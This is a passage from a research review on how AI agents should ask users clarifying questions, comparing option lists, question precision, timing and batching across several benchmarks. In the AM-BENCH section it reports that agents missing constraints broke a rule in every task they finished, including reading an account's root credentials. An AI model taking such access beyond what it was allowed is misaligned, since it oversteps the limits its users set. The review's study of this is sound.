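| Options with a default and "Other" | "Who is the report for? The board (recommended, as it received the last one), the bank, the sales team, or other?" | Most users can confirm the usual choice at a glance, and the one with auditors can type that in. | A hurried user may accept the board without reading further, and the sale still goes unmentioned. |

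For a routine question, the third form usually combines the advantages of the other two. But "Other" only helps a user whose answer is missing from the list. It doesn't prompt a user whose answer is listed to explain the reason behind it. The manager's answer, the bank, is on the list, so she has no need to open the text box, and the agent never hears about the sale.

It would help to add an optional line under the options, such as "Is there anything the bank does or doesn't need to see?" The manager could still answer with one click, but she would also have a place to mention the northern division. An open-ended question wouldn't guarantee that she mentions it either, since she might just type "The bank", as most people in the robot study would have done.

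A default works well if the agent has evidence for it, as here, and states that evidence so the user can see when it no longer applies. The agent should not recommend an option merely because it generated that one first.

### Is the user's answer on the list?

The disagreement is largely about how often the agent's list contains what the user wants, and what users do when it doesn't. Automation Anywhere's *Ask User*, the documentation for a question tool in business software, advises offering predefined choices when "the valid responses are known in advance". This is easy to apply when the choice is between fiscal and calendar quarters, but harder when the question is about the purpose of a report, because an agent that has overlooked a possibility will treat its list as complete.

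In one set of tests in the robot study, 634 searches failed. In 436 of them, the right object was missing from the robot's candidates, so no yes-or-no question about those candidates could have identified it. The proportion won't carry over to an agent writing a report, because the robot had to find the objects by exploring a building. But any list of options can omit the right answer, and wording the question better won't fix that.

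A simple formula shows how often the list has to be right:

average cost of a list = r + (1 − p) × [(1 − f) × w + f × L]

Here r is the time to read the list and choose, and w is the time to write an answer. The list contains the user's answer with probability p. If it doesn't, the user picks a wrong option anyway with probability f, which wastes time L, and otherwise writes the answer under "Other". An open-ended question takes time w, assuming for now that the agent always understands the reply.

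Suppose choosing takes 3 seconds and writing takes 9, roughly as in the robot study. The other figures are invented:

| If the answer is missing | A list is better if it contains the answer more than |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses "Other" | 33% of the time |
| Half pick a wrong option, which wastes 1 minute | 83% of the time |
| Half pick a wrong option, which wastes 10 minutes | 98% of the time |

An agent can offer options even when they are usually wrong, as long as users reliably correct a bad list. If many users settle for the nearest option instead, the agent should offer a list only when it is nearly certain that the list is complete or when a mistake is easy to fix.

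The agent can also misread written answers. If it misreads one in twenty, including those under "Other", and each misreading also wastes 10 minutes, the figure in the last row falls from 98 to about 89 percent. This drop reflects the value of an unambiguous reply. The formula still leaves out what a free reply may add, such as the sale of the northern division, which would raise the figure again.

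None of these studies measured f, the share of people who pick a wrong option when theirs is missing. An experiment could do so with people who bring their own tasks and will use the result:

1. The agent chooses one unknown to ask about and writes a list of options for every participant, whether or not the participant will see it.
2. At random, some participants get the question with no options, some get the list, and some get the list with "Other", either with or without a recommended option.
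3. For a random half of those who see a list, the researchers remove the option that the agent considers most likely.
4. The agent does the work, and participants check the result carefully and say what they had wanted.
5. The researchers compare that with the list and the reply, and record the time spent on answering, checking and correcting.

The agent writes a list of options even for people who answer freely, so the researchers can see how often the list would have included the right answer. Removing an option shows whether people who can't find their answer use "Other" or settle for something else. Asking people afterwards what they had wanted is imperfect, since seeing the result may change their minds. But asking beforehand would make them work out the answer before they saw the question, so writing an answer would look easier than it is.

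The experiment should include routine and unusual requests. If most people use "Other" when they need it, agents could reasonably offer lists by default, with room for a comment. If many pick the nearest option instead, agents should use lists only for questions with a small, known set of answers, and let users describe the purpose of their work in their own words.

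## Whether well-aimed questions do better than more questions

An agent can use its user's limited time on a few well-chosen questions or on a longer list. If aim matters more than number, the short list should do about as well as the long one. A fair test would vary either the aim or the number of questions and hold the other fixed, but most studies vary both at once.

In 2020, a team led by Hamed Zamani analysed how people responded to clarifying questions in a large web search engine, and found that they clicked on a suggested answer more often when the question was specific than when it was generic. Clicks show which questions people were willing to answer, but not whether answering got them better results.

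### Thirteen models in 38 conversations

The figures most favourable to well-aimed questions come from *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 300 tests for agents. In 38 of them, a simulated user wants professional advice on a subject such as tax, labour law or statistics. The user opens with a vague request and reveals more only when the agent asks, over at most eight rounds. One user wants to pay off part of a mortgage early. Before advising him, the agent has to find out how much he owes, the interest rate, the repayment scheme and how many instalments he has paid.

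Each model tried every task three times and passed a task only if it scored at least 0.75 out of 1 each time. To find what distinguished the models that passed often from those that didn't, Ye and colleagues compared two measures. The first was the average number of rounds in a conversation. The second, which they call question precision, averages a language-model judge's scores for how fully the questions covered a list of necessary facts, fixed when the task was written, and how logically the questions followed one another.

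| Measure | Correlation with pass rate | Share of variance explained | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 0.07 | Under 1% | −0.84 to 0.58 |
| Question precision | 0.87 | 76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |

The share of variance, which is the square of the correlation, measures how much of the difference between models is associated with the difference in their questions.

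The result for rounds is weaker than it looks, because its interval is so wide that longer conversations could be much worse or moderately better. Most models averaged three to five rounds, which left little variation to study. An agent can also ask several questions in one round, so the comparison is more about the length of the conversation than the number of questions.

"Precision" is also a slightly misleading name, because half of the metric measures coverage. The paper mentions no penalty for unnecessary questions, so an agent might raise its score by asking about more things.

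Another problem is that the precision scores count towards passing, so some of the correlation is built into the marking. In the paper's example conversation, they make up 35 percent of the completion score, which in turn makes up 80 percent of the task score. The other 20 percent is for recovering from software errors, and an agent that encounters no errors gets all of it. Suppose two such agents give equally good advice and score 0.7 on every other part of the completion score. If the judge gives one agent's questions 0.9 on both precision scores and the other's 0.5, the first agent gets 0.82 overall and passes, while the second gets 0.70 and fails.

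General ability may explain some of the rest, because a capable model could ask good questions and also give good advice without the first causing the second. *Claw-Eval* includes 161 general tasks that mostly test whether agents can operate software. Across the 13 models, pass rates on those tasks have a correlation of about 0.66 with pass rates in the conversations, judging by the published results. General task performance therefore accounts for 43 percent of the variance without any measure of questions. Comparing good and bad conversations by the same model would be a better test. Ye and colleagues analysed 1,421 individual conversations and found a correlation of 0.53 between precision and passing, but these conversations still mix strong models with weak ones.

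The judge seems fairly reliable, since its marks matched human marks on 94 of 100 sampled items. The choice of simulated user matters more. Claude Opus 4.6 played both the user and the judge, and when GPT-5.4 replaced it in both roles, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 65.8 to 34.2 percent.

### Three questions instead of five

Vijayvargiya and colleagues came closer to a controlled test, because the same coding agent did the work whichever model had asked the questions. Their question-asking model, CLARITI, is small, with 8 billion parameters. It first learned from 3,000 examples, after which it still asked about things the issue already said and reused the same templates. A second stage of training then rewarded each set of questions on four scores:

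| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Not redundant | 1 − (questions that the issue already answers ÷ all questions) |
| Not generic | 1 − (questions that resemble others in this set or in recent sets ÷ all questions) |
| Answerable | Questions that the full issue answers ÷ all questions |
| Relevant | Average weight of the kinds of information requested |

The reward is the average of the four scores. The weights in the last score come from the researchers' ranking of missing information, so questions about errors get the highest weight.

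The scores apply in order, and a set of questions that scores below 0.5 on either of the first two gets no credit for the later ones. Without the first check, the model could score high on answerability by asking for information it had just been given.

The final test used 250 shortened issues. A simulated user drew on the full issue to answer the questions, and then the coding agent started work.

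| Who asked | Questions per issue | Success | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% | 56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% | 89 |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% | 92 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 0 | 41.6% | 104 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three issues, which could easily be chance, but it asked 41 percent fewer questions. The information-gain clarifier had a similar advantage over a larger untrained model.

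One of the issues was the earlier example of unwanted spaces in a PDF, made by a documentation program called Sphinx. These are the three models' questions in summary, with the verdict of the judge on each:

| GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 | CLARITI |
|---|---|---|
| Which versions of four programs are you using, and do you have custom settings? (answerable) | Which versions and operating system are you using, and what command builds the PDF? (answerable) | Can you share screenshots of the correct and incorrect output? (answerable) |
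| Can you give a minimal example, and do the spaces appear without surrounding text? (redundant) | How did you define the Python formatting, and can you share the configuration and an example? (answerable) | Can you give an example that reproduces the problem with Python highlighting? (answerable) |
| What is the exact build process, including commands and custom scripts? (answerable) | Can you share a minimal project and the intermediate file, and are the spaces explicit or "TeX glue"? (unanswerable) | Which software versions are relevant? (answerable) |
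| Does it affect other languages, or the web version? (unanswerable) | When did this start, and which versions were unaffected? (answerable) | |

CLARITI first asked for evidence of the error itself, which neither of the others requested. Over the whole test, 26 percent of its questions sought error information, compared with 10 percent of GPT-5's. CLARITI also asked for less at a time. GPT-5's four numbered questions contain at least seven separate requests, so counting them as four understates the user's work.

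However, CLARITI's third question would suit almost any bug report. CLARITI does better in this example because it asks about useful subjects and keeps its requests small, and not always because its wording is specific.

On another issue, GPT-5 nano's questions were all redundant and GPT-5's were all unanswerable. CLARITI produced no questions, which left the gap in the request but took none of the user's time.

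### When fewer questions did worse

To find out which rewards mattered, the researchers trained versions of CLARITI without some of them:

| Version | Success | Questions per issue | Share judged answerable | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only, no rewards | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% | 0.58 |
| Without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% | 0.61 |
| Without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% | 0.60 |
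| All four rewards | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% | 0.62 |

Without the answerability reward, the agent solved 31 fewer issues and did barely better than with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's instructions. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37 to 34 percent. GPT-5 nano's questions were also 34 percent answerable, and the agent solved 29.6 percent of the issues with them. Something other than answerability, as the judge measured it, must explain much of the fall. The paper gives only one figure for each version, so the cause could be luck in training.

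The first row is evidence that the number of questions matters too. The version trained only on examples matched GPT-5's scores of 37 percent and 0.58 on the two judged qualities, so by the researchers' measures its questions were equally well aimed. But it asked only 1.5 questions per issue, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5, and its success rate was 24.2 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for GPT-5.

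Multiplying the number of questions by the share judged answerable gives a rough idea of why. By this estimate, the examples-only version got about 0.6 useful replies per issue, the finished CLARITI 1.1 and GPT-5 1.9. CLARITI matched GPT-5 with fewer useful replies, so its aim seems to have helped, but 0.6 was evidently too few. A short list of questions has an advantage only if it still covers the facts the task depends on.

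### What each question gained

Results were also mixed in the *LHAW* experiments. Pu and colleagues gave five models from late 2025 a tool for questioning a simulated user and tested them on 285 incomplete tasks from three collections. These pairs show how much the results varied, with the gain per question in percentage points.

| Tasks | Model | Attempts in which it asked | Success without and with questions | Gain per question |
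|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 0.17 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 0.07 |
| Office work | Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 32% → 37% | 0.24 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 87% | 34% → 40% | 0.04 |
| Programming | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% → 79% | 0.00 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% → 91% | 0.08 |

On the tool-use tasks, both models gained 32 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer than half as many questions as the other model, which is consistent with the view that aim matters more than the number of questions. The programming results suggest that asking more can help. GPT-5.2 asked in most attempts and gained 22 points, while Sonnet seldom asked and gained nothing, although Sonnet had less room to improve. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question, but it rarely asked and gained only 5 points.

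The number of questions worth asking also depends on how much information is missing. Asking questions raised Claude Opus 4.5's success on the tool-use tasks by 13 points when the researchers had removed one piece of information, and by 42 points when they had removed two. A fixed limit of one question would suit tasks missing one piece better than tasks missing two.

Pu and colleagues also had a language model look for faults in every attempt that included a question. It found a problem with question quality in 97 percent of GPT-5.2's attempts and 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's, most often a compound question. It judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38 percent of its attempts and Opus in 15 percent.

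GPT-5.2 still gained about as much as any other model on the tool-use and office tasks, and far more on programming. This may be because the simulated user answers as many parts of a compound question as it can.

Asking too little was the fault more clearly linked to failure. Across all five models, the judge found it in 26 percent of the attempts that included questions and 48 percent of those that failed.

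### Telling the agent that questions are costly

If agents knew which of their questions were least useful, telling them to ask less would remove those first and raise the average gain per question. Pu and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tool-use tasks. They added one of three notes to its instructions, saying that the user was waiting to help, was available but working on something else, or was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Progress is the average share of a task's intermediate goals that the agent met. Without questions, it was 39.3 percent.

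| What the agent was told | Questions in 300 attempts | Progress gained | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is waiting to help | 266 | 25.6 points | 0.09 |
| The user is available | 241 | 23.8 points | 0.10 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points | 0.13 |
| The user is very busy | 124 | 16.7 points | 0.13 |

With the note about the executive, the agent asked 62 fewer questions and made 6.6 points less progress than with no note, a loss of about 0.11 points per question. That is nearly as much as the average question had gained, so the agent gave up useful questions along with poor ones. With the note about the waiting user, it asked 80 more questions than with no note but gained only 2.3 points, or about 0.03 points per extra question.

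The agent had some sense of when a question mattered. It asked 0.99 questions per attempt when the missing information was essential and the user was waiting, but 0.22 when it could infer the information and the user was busy. A general instruction to ask less didn't make its average question noticeably better. Having the agent compare its possible questions and drop the weakest would probably help more.

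For this model, the returns also diminished. Going from 124 to 186 questions helped far more than going from 186 to 266. Whether either increase justified the extra interruptions depends on how much the user minds them, which the experiment didn't measure.

### Which gaps agents ask about

Agents can also fail to ask about the gaps that matter most. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 48 tasks, each in a complete version and six incomplete ones, where the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with information and carry out its actions.

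No agent received a reply to its questions, so the gains from asking are estimates. Whenever an agent asked something, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of that attempt with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. They left the other attempts unchanged:

estimated gain = share of attempts that asked × average improvement in those attempts

| What was wrong with the request | Success without replies | Attempts that asked | Improvement in those attempts | Estimated gain overall |
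|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 13.2% | 50 points | 6.6 points |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 31.8% | 76 points | 24.1 points |
| Ambiguous context | 27.8% | 11.7% | 56 points | 6.6 points |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 15.6% | 62 points | 9.6 points |
| Ambiguous constraint | 33.7% | 5.8% | 54 points | 3.1 points |
| Missing constraint | 0.0% | 4.9% | 65 points | 3.2 points |

The overall gain for constraints in the last column is small because agents rarely asked about them. In the attempts where they did ask, the estimated improvement was as large for constraints as for context.

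Most of these constraints limit what an agent may open or do. When the instructions left them out, agents finished 77.5 percent of the tasks but broke a rule in every one they finished. In one task, they set up online storage correctly but read an account's root credentials in the process, which they hadn't done with the full instructions. The agents saw no sign of a problem, so they had no obvious reason to ask.

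In *LHAW*, by contrast, clarifying missing constraints produced some of the largest gains. On tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 improved by 41 points when a constraint was missing and by 31 when part of the goal was missing. The constraint in these tasks is often a number or date the agent needs, such as how many customers to list. The value of a question depends more on whether the agent can proceed without noticing the gap than on whether the question concerns a "constraint".

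The estimates assume that any question, vague or precise, would get all the missing information. They therefore show where asking would help, but not how precise the question has to be. They are probably too high for real users, who may give only part of what the agent needs.

### Where a generic question still helps

The tasks with missing constraints strengthen the case for adding a generic question, such as "Is there anything I shouldn't open or change?", when the stakes are high. If that question revealed the constraint in only one attempt in five, and the agent then succeeded 76.5 percent of the time, as it does with complete instructions, success on these tasks would rise from zero to about 15 percent. That is several times the estimated gain from the questions agents actually asked.

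Users would tire of that question if the agent asked it before every task, including those with no hidden rules. It makes most sense when the agent is about to work with passwords, private files or anything it can't restore.

A broad question can also work when the user knows the subject better than the agent. In the example conversation from *Claw-Eval*, a simulated professor reports a warning from her statistics software. The agent lists four possible causes and asks her to describe her study. She objects to working through a general checklist, but then supplies the design, the group sizes and the pattern in her data. The judge gave the agent only 0.55 for how well its questions covered the necessary facts, but the agent passed with 0.82 overall.

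The CLARITI experiment couldn't have found a benefit from generic questions, because its training penalised questions that would fit many issues and its judge followed a rule to mark down generic requests.

### Separating aim from number

In all the experiments where agents received answers, the answers came from simulated users, which probably makes long lists of questions look better than they would with real users. The comparison between CLARITI and GPT-5 may also be dated, because GPT-5 is from 2025 and a newer model might choose a short, well-aimed list without special training.

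A better experiment would have an agent write eight questions for each task and rank them by how much it expects the answers to improve the result. The experimenter would then randomly assign the user to receive the best two, the best five, all eight, a random two, or a random five. Comparing the best two with a random two would test aim with the number fixed, and comparing a random two with a random five would test number without changing the aim. If the best two did as well as all eight, the other six would have wasted the user's time. If a random five beat the best two, asking more questions would have made up for poor aim.

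Half of each group could also get a generic question at the end. Participants should bring their own work, so that they have needs and rules the researchers didn't plan. The marks should depend only on the finished result, not on how good the questions looked.

With success rates near 36 percent, such an experiment would need roughly 4,000 tasks in each group to reliably detect a difference of 3 percentage points, but only about 360 to detect one of 10 points. Giving every group the same tasks would reduce these numbers, but if a participant answered two versions of the list, the first would affect their answers to the second.

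## Whether timing, order and batching change what the agent learns

The arguments for asking early and for asking one question at a time both lead to testable predictions. If a wrong guess wastes the work built on it, a missing fact should be worth less the later it arrives. An agent should also learn more from four questions asked in turn than from four sent together, if each answer helps it choose the next question. Experiments without people partly support both predictions, with exceptions that affect when an agent should ask. The few studies with people are mostly small.

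### Supplying the missing fact at a chosen moment

To isolate the effect of timing, Gulati and colleagues switched off the agent's question tool and supplied the missing fact themselves as a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." Comparing agents that ask early with agents that ask late wouldn't isolate this effect, because the early ones may just be better at noticing gaps.

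They used 84 incomplete tasks from LHAW, the collection of deliberately shortened requests:

| Source of tasks | Kind of work | Tasks | Actions needed with the full request |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Using software tools | 36 | 6 to 20 |
| TheAgentCompany | Office work | 30 | 6 to 49 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | 18 | 1 to 121 |

For each task and each model, the researchers:

1. ran the full request three times and averaged the number of actions;
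2. marked the points 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the way through that number, rounding down but never going below one action;
3. ran the incomplete request three times for each point, supplying the fact when the agent reached it;
4. ran the incomplete request three more times without ever supplying the fact.

If a task normally takes ten actions, the agent gets the fact after action 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. Four models did the MCP-Atlas tasks and three did the others, for a total of 6,048 runs.

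The score is again pass@3, which requires only one success in three attempts. If each attempt independently had a 40 percent chance of success, pass@3 would be 78 percent (1 − 0.6³). With a 16 percent chance, it would still be about 41 percent.

### What late information was worth

These are the pass@3 scores for the main kinds of missing information:

| Tasks | Missing | Full request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
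|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| | Input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| | Constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| | Input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| | Constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
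| TheAgentCompany | Goal | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| | Input | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Timing has its clearest effect in the first row. Agents that learned the goal at 10 percent did almost as well as those given the full request. Those that learned it at 30 percent lost most of that advantage, and by 70 percent the information no longer helped. In one task, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet, but the agents assumed JSON. They wrote the right kind of file if they were told at the start. When they were told halfway through, two of three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90 percent all three had finished in the wrong format.

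Gulati and colleagues overstate their findings when they write in their summary that goal information "loses nearly all value after 10% of execution". Agents given the goal at 30 percent of execution still scored 10 points higher than agents that never learned it, which is a quarter of the 40-point gap between the full and incomplete requests. When the missing fact was essential to success, the researchers found a statistically significant benefit from supplying the goal as late as 30 percent.

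The MCP-Atlas tasks take at most 20 actions, so "10 percent" means after the first action, or the second in the longest tasks. These agents needed to know the goal almost immediately. This result doesn't show that an agent with a 200-action job can safely take 20 actions before asking.

The value of input information, such as where the data is, faded more slowly on MCP-Atlas, and Gulati and colleagues conclude that it remains useful until about halfway through the task. But this information was worth less even when supplied at the start, and supplying it 30 or 50 percent of the way through raised the score by only 3 points over never supplying it. The comparison covered 28 combinations of task and model, so 3 points is about one combination. Late answers added little because the agents could often find the data themselves, for instance by listing a database's tables to find the customer records.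 That ability is a better reason to delay the question than any evidence that late answers work well.

The MCP-Atlas tasks don't show whether supplying missing constraints helps, because agents did just as badly with the full request. In the programming tasks, supplying the constraints at the start raised scores by 25 points, and supplying them 90 percent of the way through raised scores by 12.

The programming results also contradict the summary's claim that any clarification after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than none. On the programming tasks, goal, input and constraint information all helped at every point tested. Among the larger groups, a late answer did noticeably worse than none only when input information arrived at 90 percent on MCP-Atlas, and that difference amounts to two or three combinations of task and model. However, the programming results understate the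 harm of late answers, because some tasks took only one action with the full request, so all five points fell at the same moment.

Background knowledge, the fourth kind of information, had only 17 combinations across two sets of tasks, which is too few to judge. The office tasks also give little evidence on timing, because agents rarely succeeded at them even with the full request.

### How much work depends on the fact

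Gulati and colleagues had predicted these patterns from a model of commitment, the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing fact. As commitment rises, the upper limit on an answer's value, described earlier, falls. They expected commitment to rise quickly when the missing fact is a goal and steadily when it is an input. Learning a constraint late can also lead an agent to make errors when it revises its work. In one office task, agents that learned halfway through that a budget should be in thousands rescaled their figures and sometimes introduced rounding errors.

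Rearranging the formula shows what the scores can reveal about commitment:

commitment so far ≤ 1 − (benefit of the answer now ÷ benefit at the start)

For goals on MCP-Atlas, the benefit fell from 0.40 at the start to 0.10 at 30 percent, so at most 75 percent of the actions by then could have depended on the goal. The same calculation for inputs gives a limit of about 88 percent. These limits don't show that agents commit to goals faster than to inputs, and the researchers didn't count which actions actually depended on each fact. The model is a reasonable explanation of why timing matters, but the experiment doesn't confirm the different rates the model assumes.

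The researchers measured the share of actions before the message that never appeared in runs with the full request. In office tasks, this share rose from zero when the message came 10 percent of the way through to 22 percent when it came 90 percent of the way through. The first few actions were steps like opening a browser and finding the right page, which the agent would have taken whatever the user wanted. An agent can therefore do some preparation before asking without wasting work. On MCP-Atlas, the share started at 38 percent and rose to 53 percent, though some of those actions helped the agent understand the data.

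### When models chose to ask

In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking questions and let them decide when to use it. Each model completed 100 sessions on seven office tasks.

| Model | Sessions in which it asked | Average point of its first question | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 23 |
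| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | — | 0 |

The models chose when to ask, but their instructions said that the task might be missing critical information and told them to ask for it. How often they asked also depends on the set-up, since GPT-5.2 asked much more often on the office tasks in the LHAW experiments.

Newer models have since replaced all three. Gulati and colleagues argue that the best time to ask depends mainly on the task, because the models in the forced-timing experiment tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If so, the results should carry over to newer models. But the models would also tend to agree if some tasks were harder than others regardless of when the missing fact arrived.

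GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked so late that goal information would have helped little on MCP-Atlas. But they were working on office tasks, where goal information hadn't helped at any point, so the study doesn't show that asking late hurt their results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11 percent of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3 percent, even though GPT-5.2 asked earlier and, according to the researchers, more specifically. Differences in general ability could easily explain this gap.

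### The same number of questions over more turns

Asking early doesn't settle whether to ask everything together. The most direct evidence on that comes from MT-INFOSEEK, a set of 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge that Huang and colleagues published in August 2026 with *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*

In the problems with a fixed list of possible questions, they measure how much is missing by a number, k:

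k = size of the smallest set of facts that is certain to settle the answer, whatever those facts turn out to be

Suppose the agent preparing the quarterly report needs to know which months each quarter covers. It may have to learn whether the user wants fiscal quarters and, if so, when the fiscal year begins. Here k is 2, because the agent may need both facts but never needs more. If the user wants calendar quarters, the first answer is enough, so an agent that asks one question at a time may need fewer than k questions.

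The logic problems are about a person called Alice. A rule might be that anyone who is plain and proud is smart, and the model has to work out whether Alice is smart by asking about her other traits. The main measure is whether the model has gathered enough information to settle the question, regardless of the answer it then gives.

Huang and colleagues varied the number of turns and the number of questions allowed in each. In the logic and gene-regulation problems, models often gathered more of the necessary information when they could spread the same number of questions over more turns. The rule about Alice suggests why. If the model learns that she isn't plain, that rule can't show that she is smart, and the model can use its next question to check a different rule. A model that asks about both traits in the same turn has already used that question.

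Models also have trouble planning a complete batch of questions. In one test, they had to name up to four facts to ask about without seeing any answers. When three facts were necessary, GPT-5 named an average of 42 percent of them. When it could ask one question at a time, it gathered enough information in 95.5 percent of the three-fact problems, using 4.7 questions on average. The tests use different measures, and the second allowed more questions, but the gap suggests that GPT-5 relied heavily on the replies to decide what to ask next.

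Part of the difficulty is that models underestimate how much information is missing. GPT-5 gave the correct number of missing facts in 93.5 percent of problems missing one, 50 percent of those missing two and 25.5 percent of those missing three. When two facts were missing, models guessed too low about four times as often as too high. An agent that undercounts will tend to leave questions out of a batch, and without a second round it can't add them.

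### Stopping after too few questions

Asking questions one at a time has its own risk, since the agent has to decide after every reply whether it knows enough. The mathematics problems are school exercises written as equations with some quantities missing. Several models did well on them when they requested all the missing quantities in one turn, but did worse when they had to ask for one at a time, because they stopped too early and guessed the rest.

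Most of this drop appeared in a harder version of the problems, with longer chains of calculation. These are the results there when four quantities were missing and models could ask for only one per turn:

| Model | Average number of questions | Problems in which it learned enough |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.0 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0 | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.5 | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.8 | 42% |
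| Qwen3 30B | 1.1 | 26% |

The difference from the logic problems makes sense because, in an exercise about the total cost of four items, knowing one price doesn't remove the need to know the others. A model can use the equations to list all its questions at the start, so extra turns bring no new guidance and only give it more chances to stop. The earlier comparison of burdens also favoured batching independent questions, but there the reason was that it spares the user interruptions.

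Requiring a minimum number of questions can partly correct early stopping. In the logic problems with three missing facts, Huang and colleagues rejected any answer that a model gave before it had asked three questions. The share of problems in which Qwen3 30B learned enough rose from 27.5 to 53.2 percent. GPT-5 mini rose only from 85.8 to 88.7 percent, which could be chance. The researchers knew how many facts were missing. An agent normally doesn't, but it could list the gaps before its first question and check, before starting work, that each one has an answer or a stated assumption.

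### Asking in the right order

Huang and colleagues used medical problems based on published diagnostic pathways to study the order of questions. A pathway is a branching chart in which each finding determines what to check next. For a patient with pelvic pain, for example, the next examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. The model asked a simulated patient one question at a time and then chose a recommendation.

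Models made the correct recommendation more often when they asked questions in the pathway's order, even in conversations where they eventually obtained every necessary fact. The effect was larger when more facts were missing and when the list of permitted questions included more irrelevant ones. Obtaining the necessary facts was usually the strongest predictor of a correct recommendation, and asking in the right order was usually second.

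Comparing different models shows how much more the facts mattered than the order. These are the scores with four missing facts and ten added distractors:

| Model | Correct recommendations | Necessary facts obtained | Order score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 84% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 79% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 55% | 67% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34% | 54% | 0.84 |

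The model with the best order score gave the fewest correct recommendations because it didn't ask enough and missed almost half of the facts.

The benefit of good order may also be smaller than it looks. Huang and colleagues compared conversations in which a model happened to follow the pathway with ones in which it didn't, rather than having a model ask the same questions in different orders. A model that can identify the right pathway for a patient will tend to ask in the right order and also make the right recommendation. They partly addressed this by giving models the source pathways to read, and order still mattered. But a model could still misread the pathway, which would harm both the order of its questions and its final answer.

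### When information arrives in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Philippe Laban and others, seems to contradict the claim that spreading questions out helps. Laban and his colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several messages. Models did worse than when they received everything at once. *Asking Questions the Right Way*, by Sankar, Yadav and colleagues (2026), puts the drop in accuracy at 39 percent.

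The two results are compatible because they concern different problems. MT-INFOSEEK tests whether a model can find out what it needs, while Laban and his colleagues tested whether it can use information that arrives over several messages. According to Sankar and colleagues, the models made assumptions about the vague first message, treated their own mistaken replies as fact and failed to correct themselves later. A model that waits for the answers before attempting the task has no mistaken draft to build on. Premature attempts may therefore be a bigger problem than the number of messages, though splitting up the information may do some harm by itself.

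An agent could avoid this problem by collecting the answers first, combining them with the original request into one complete brief, and then working from that brief. It could still choose each question in light of earlier replies, and the model would receive something closer to the complete instructions that it handles best. Neither study tested this approach, but two recent question-asking systems use it.

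### Answering questions before the first draft

One of those systems, described in *Thinking Inside the Box* by Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, helps people design software interfaces. The user describes a project in one to three sentences and lists the information it should display. The system then asks about five subjects: where people will use the interface, its tone, the main actions it should support, what should stand out and what to avoid. For each subject, it shows three questions at a time, and the user can request more. Each question has some options and a box for comments. A program condenses the answers into a single set of instructions before the model writes any code.

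Twelve people each built two interfaces, a planet explorer and an encyclopedia of fantasy creatures, using this system's guided questions for one and typing requests freely for the other. With the guided questions, people took longer to produce their first request but needed significantly fewer revisions afterwards. In interviews, they said the questions made them think more carefully about what they wanted, though some found them slow or restrictive.

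This supports asking before work begins, as long as the user doesn't mind a slower start. But the study compared guided questions only with no guided questions, so it can't show that the same questions would have been less useful after a first draft. Someone designing an encyclopedia of creatures might find it easier to say what should stand out once they can see a page. Fewer revisions also don't prove a better result, since people who have already spent time answering questions may be quicker to accept what they get.

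The other system, PAWNI, asks questions about a complex task and turns the answers into a detailed prompt. Sankar and colleagues tried it with four people:

| Measure | Without PAWNI | With PAWNI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended elements present in the prompt | 42% | 91% |
| Workload on the NASA-TLX scale | 39.6 | 21.7 |
| Requests needed for a satisfactory result | 1 to 12 | 1 |

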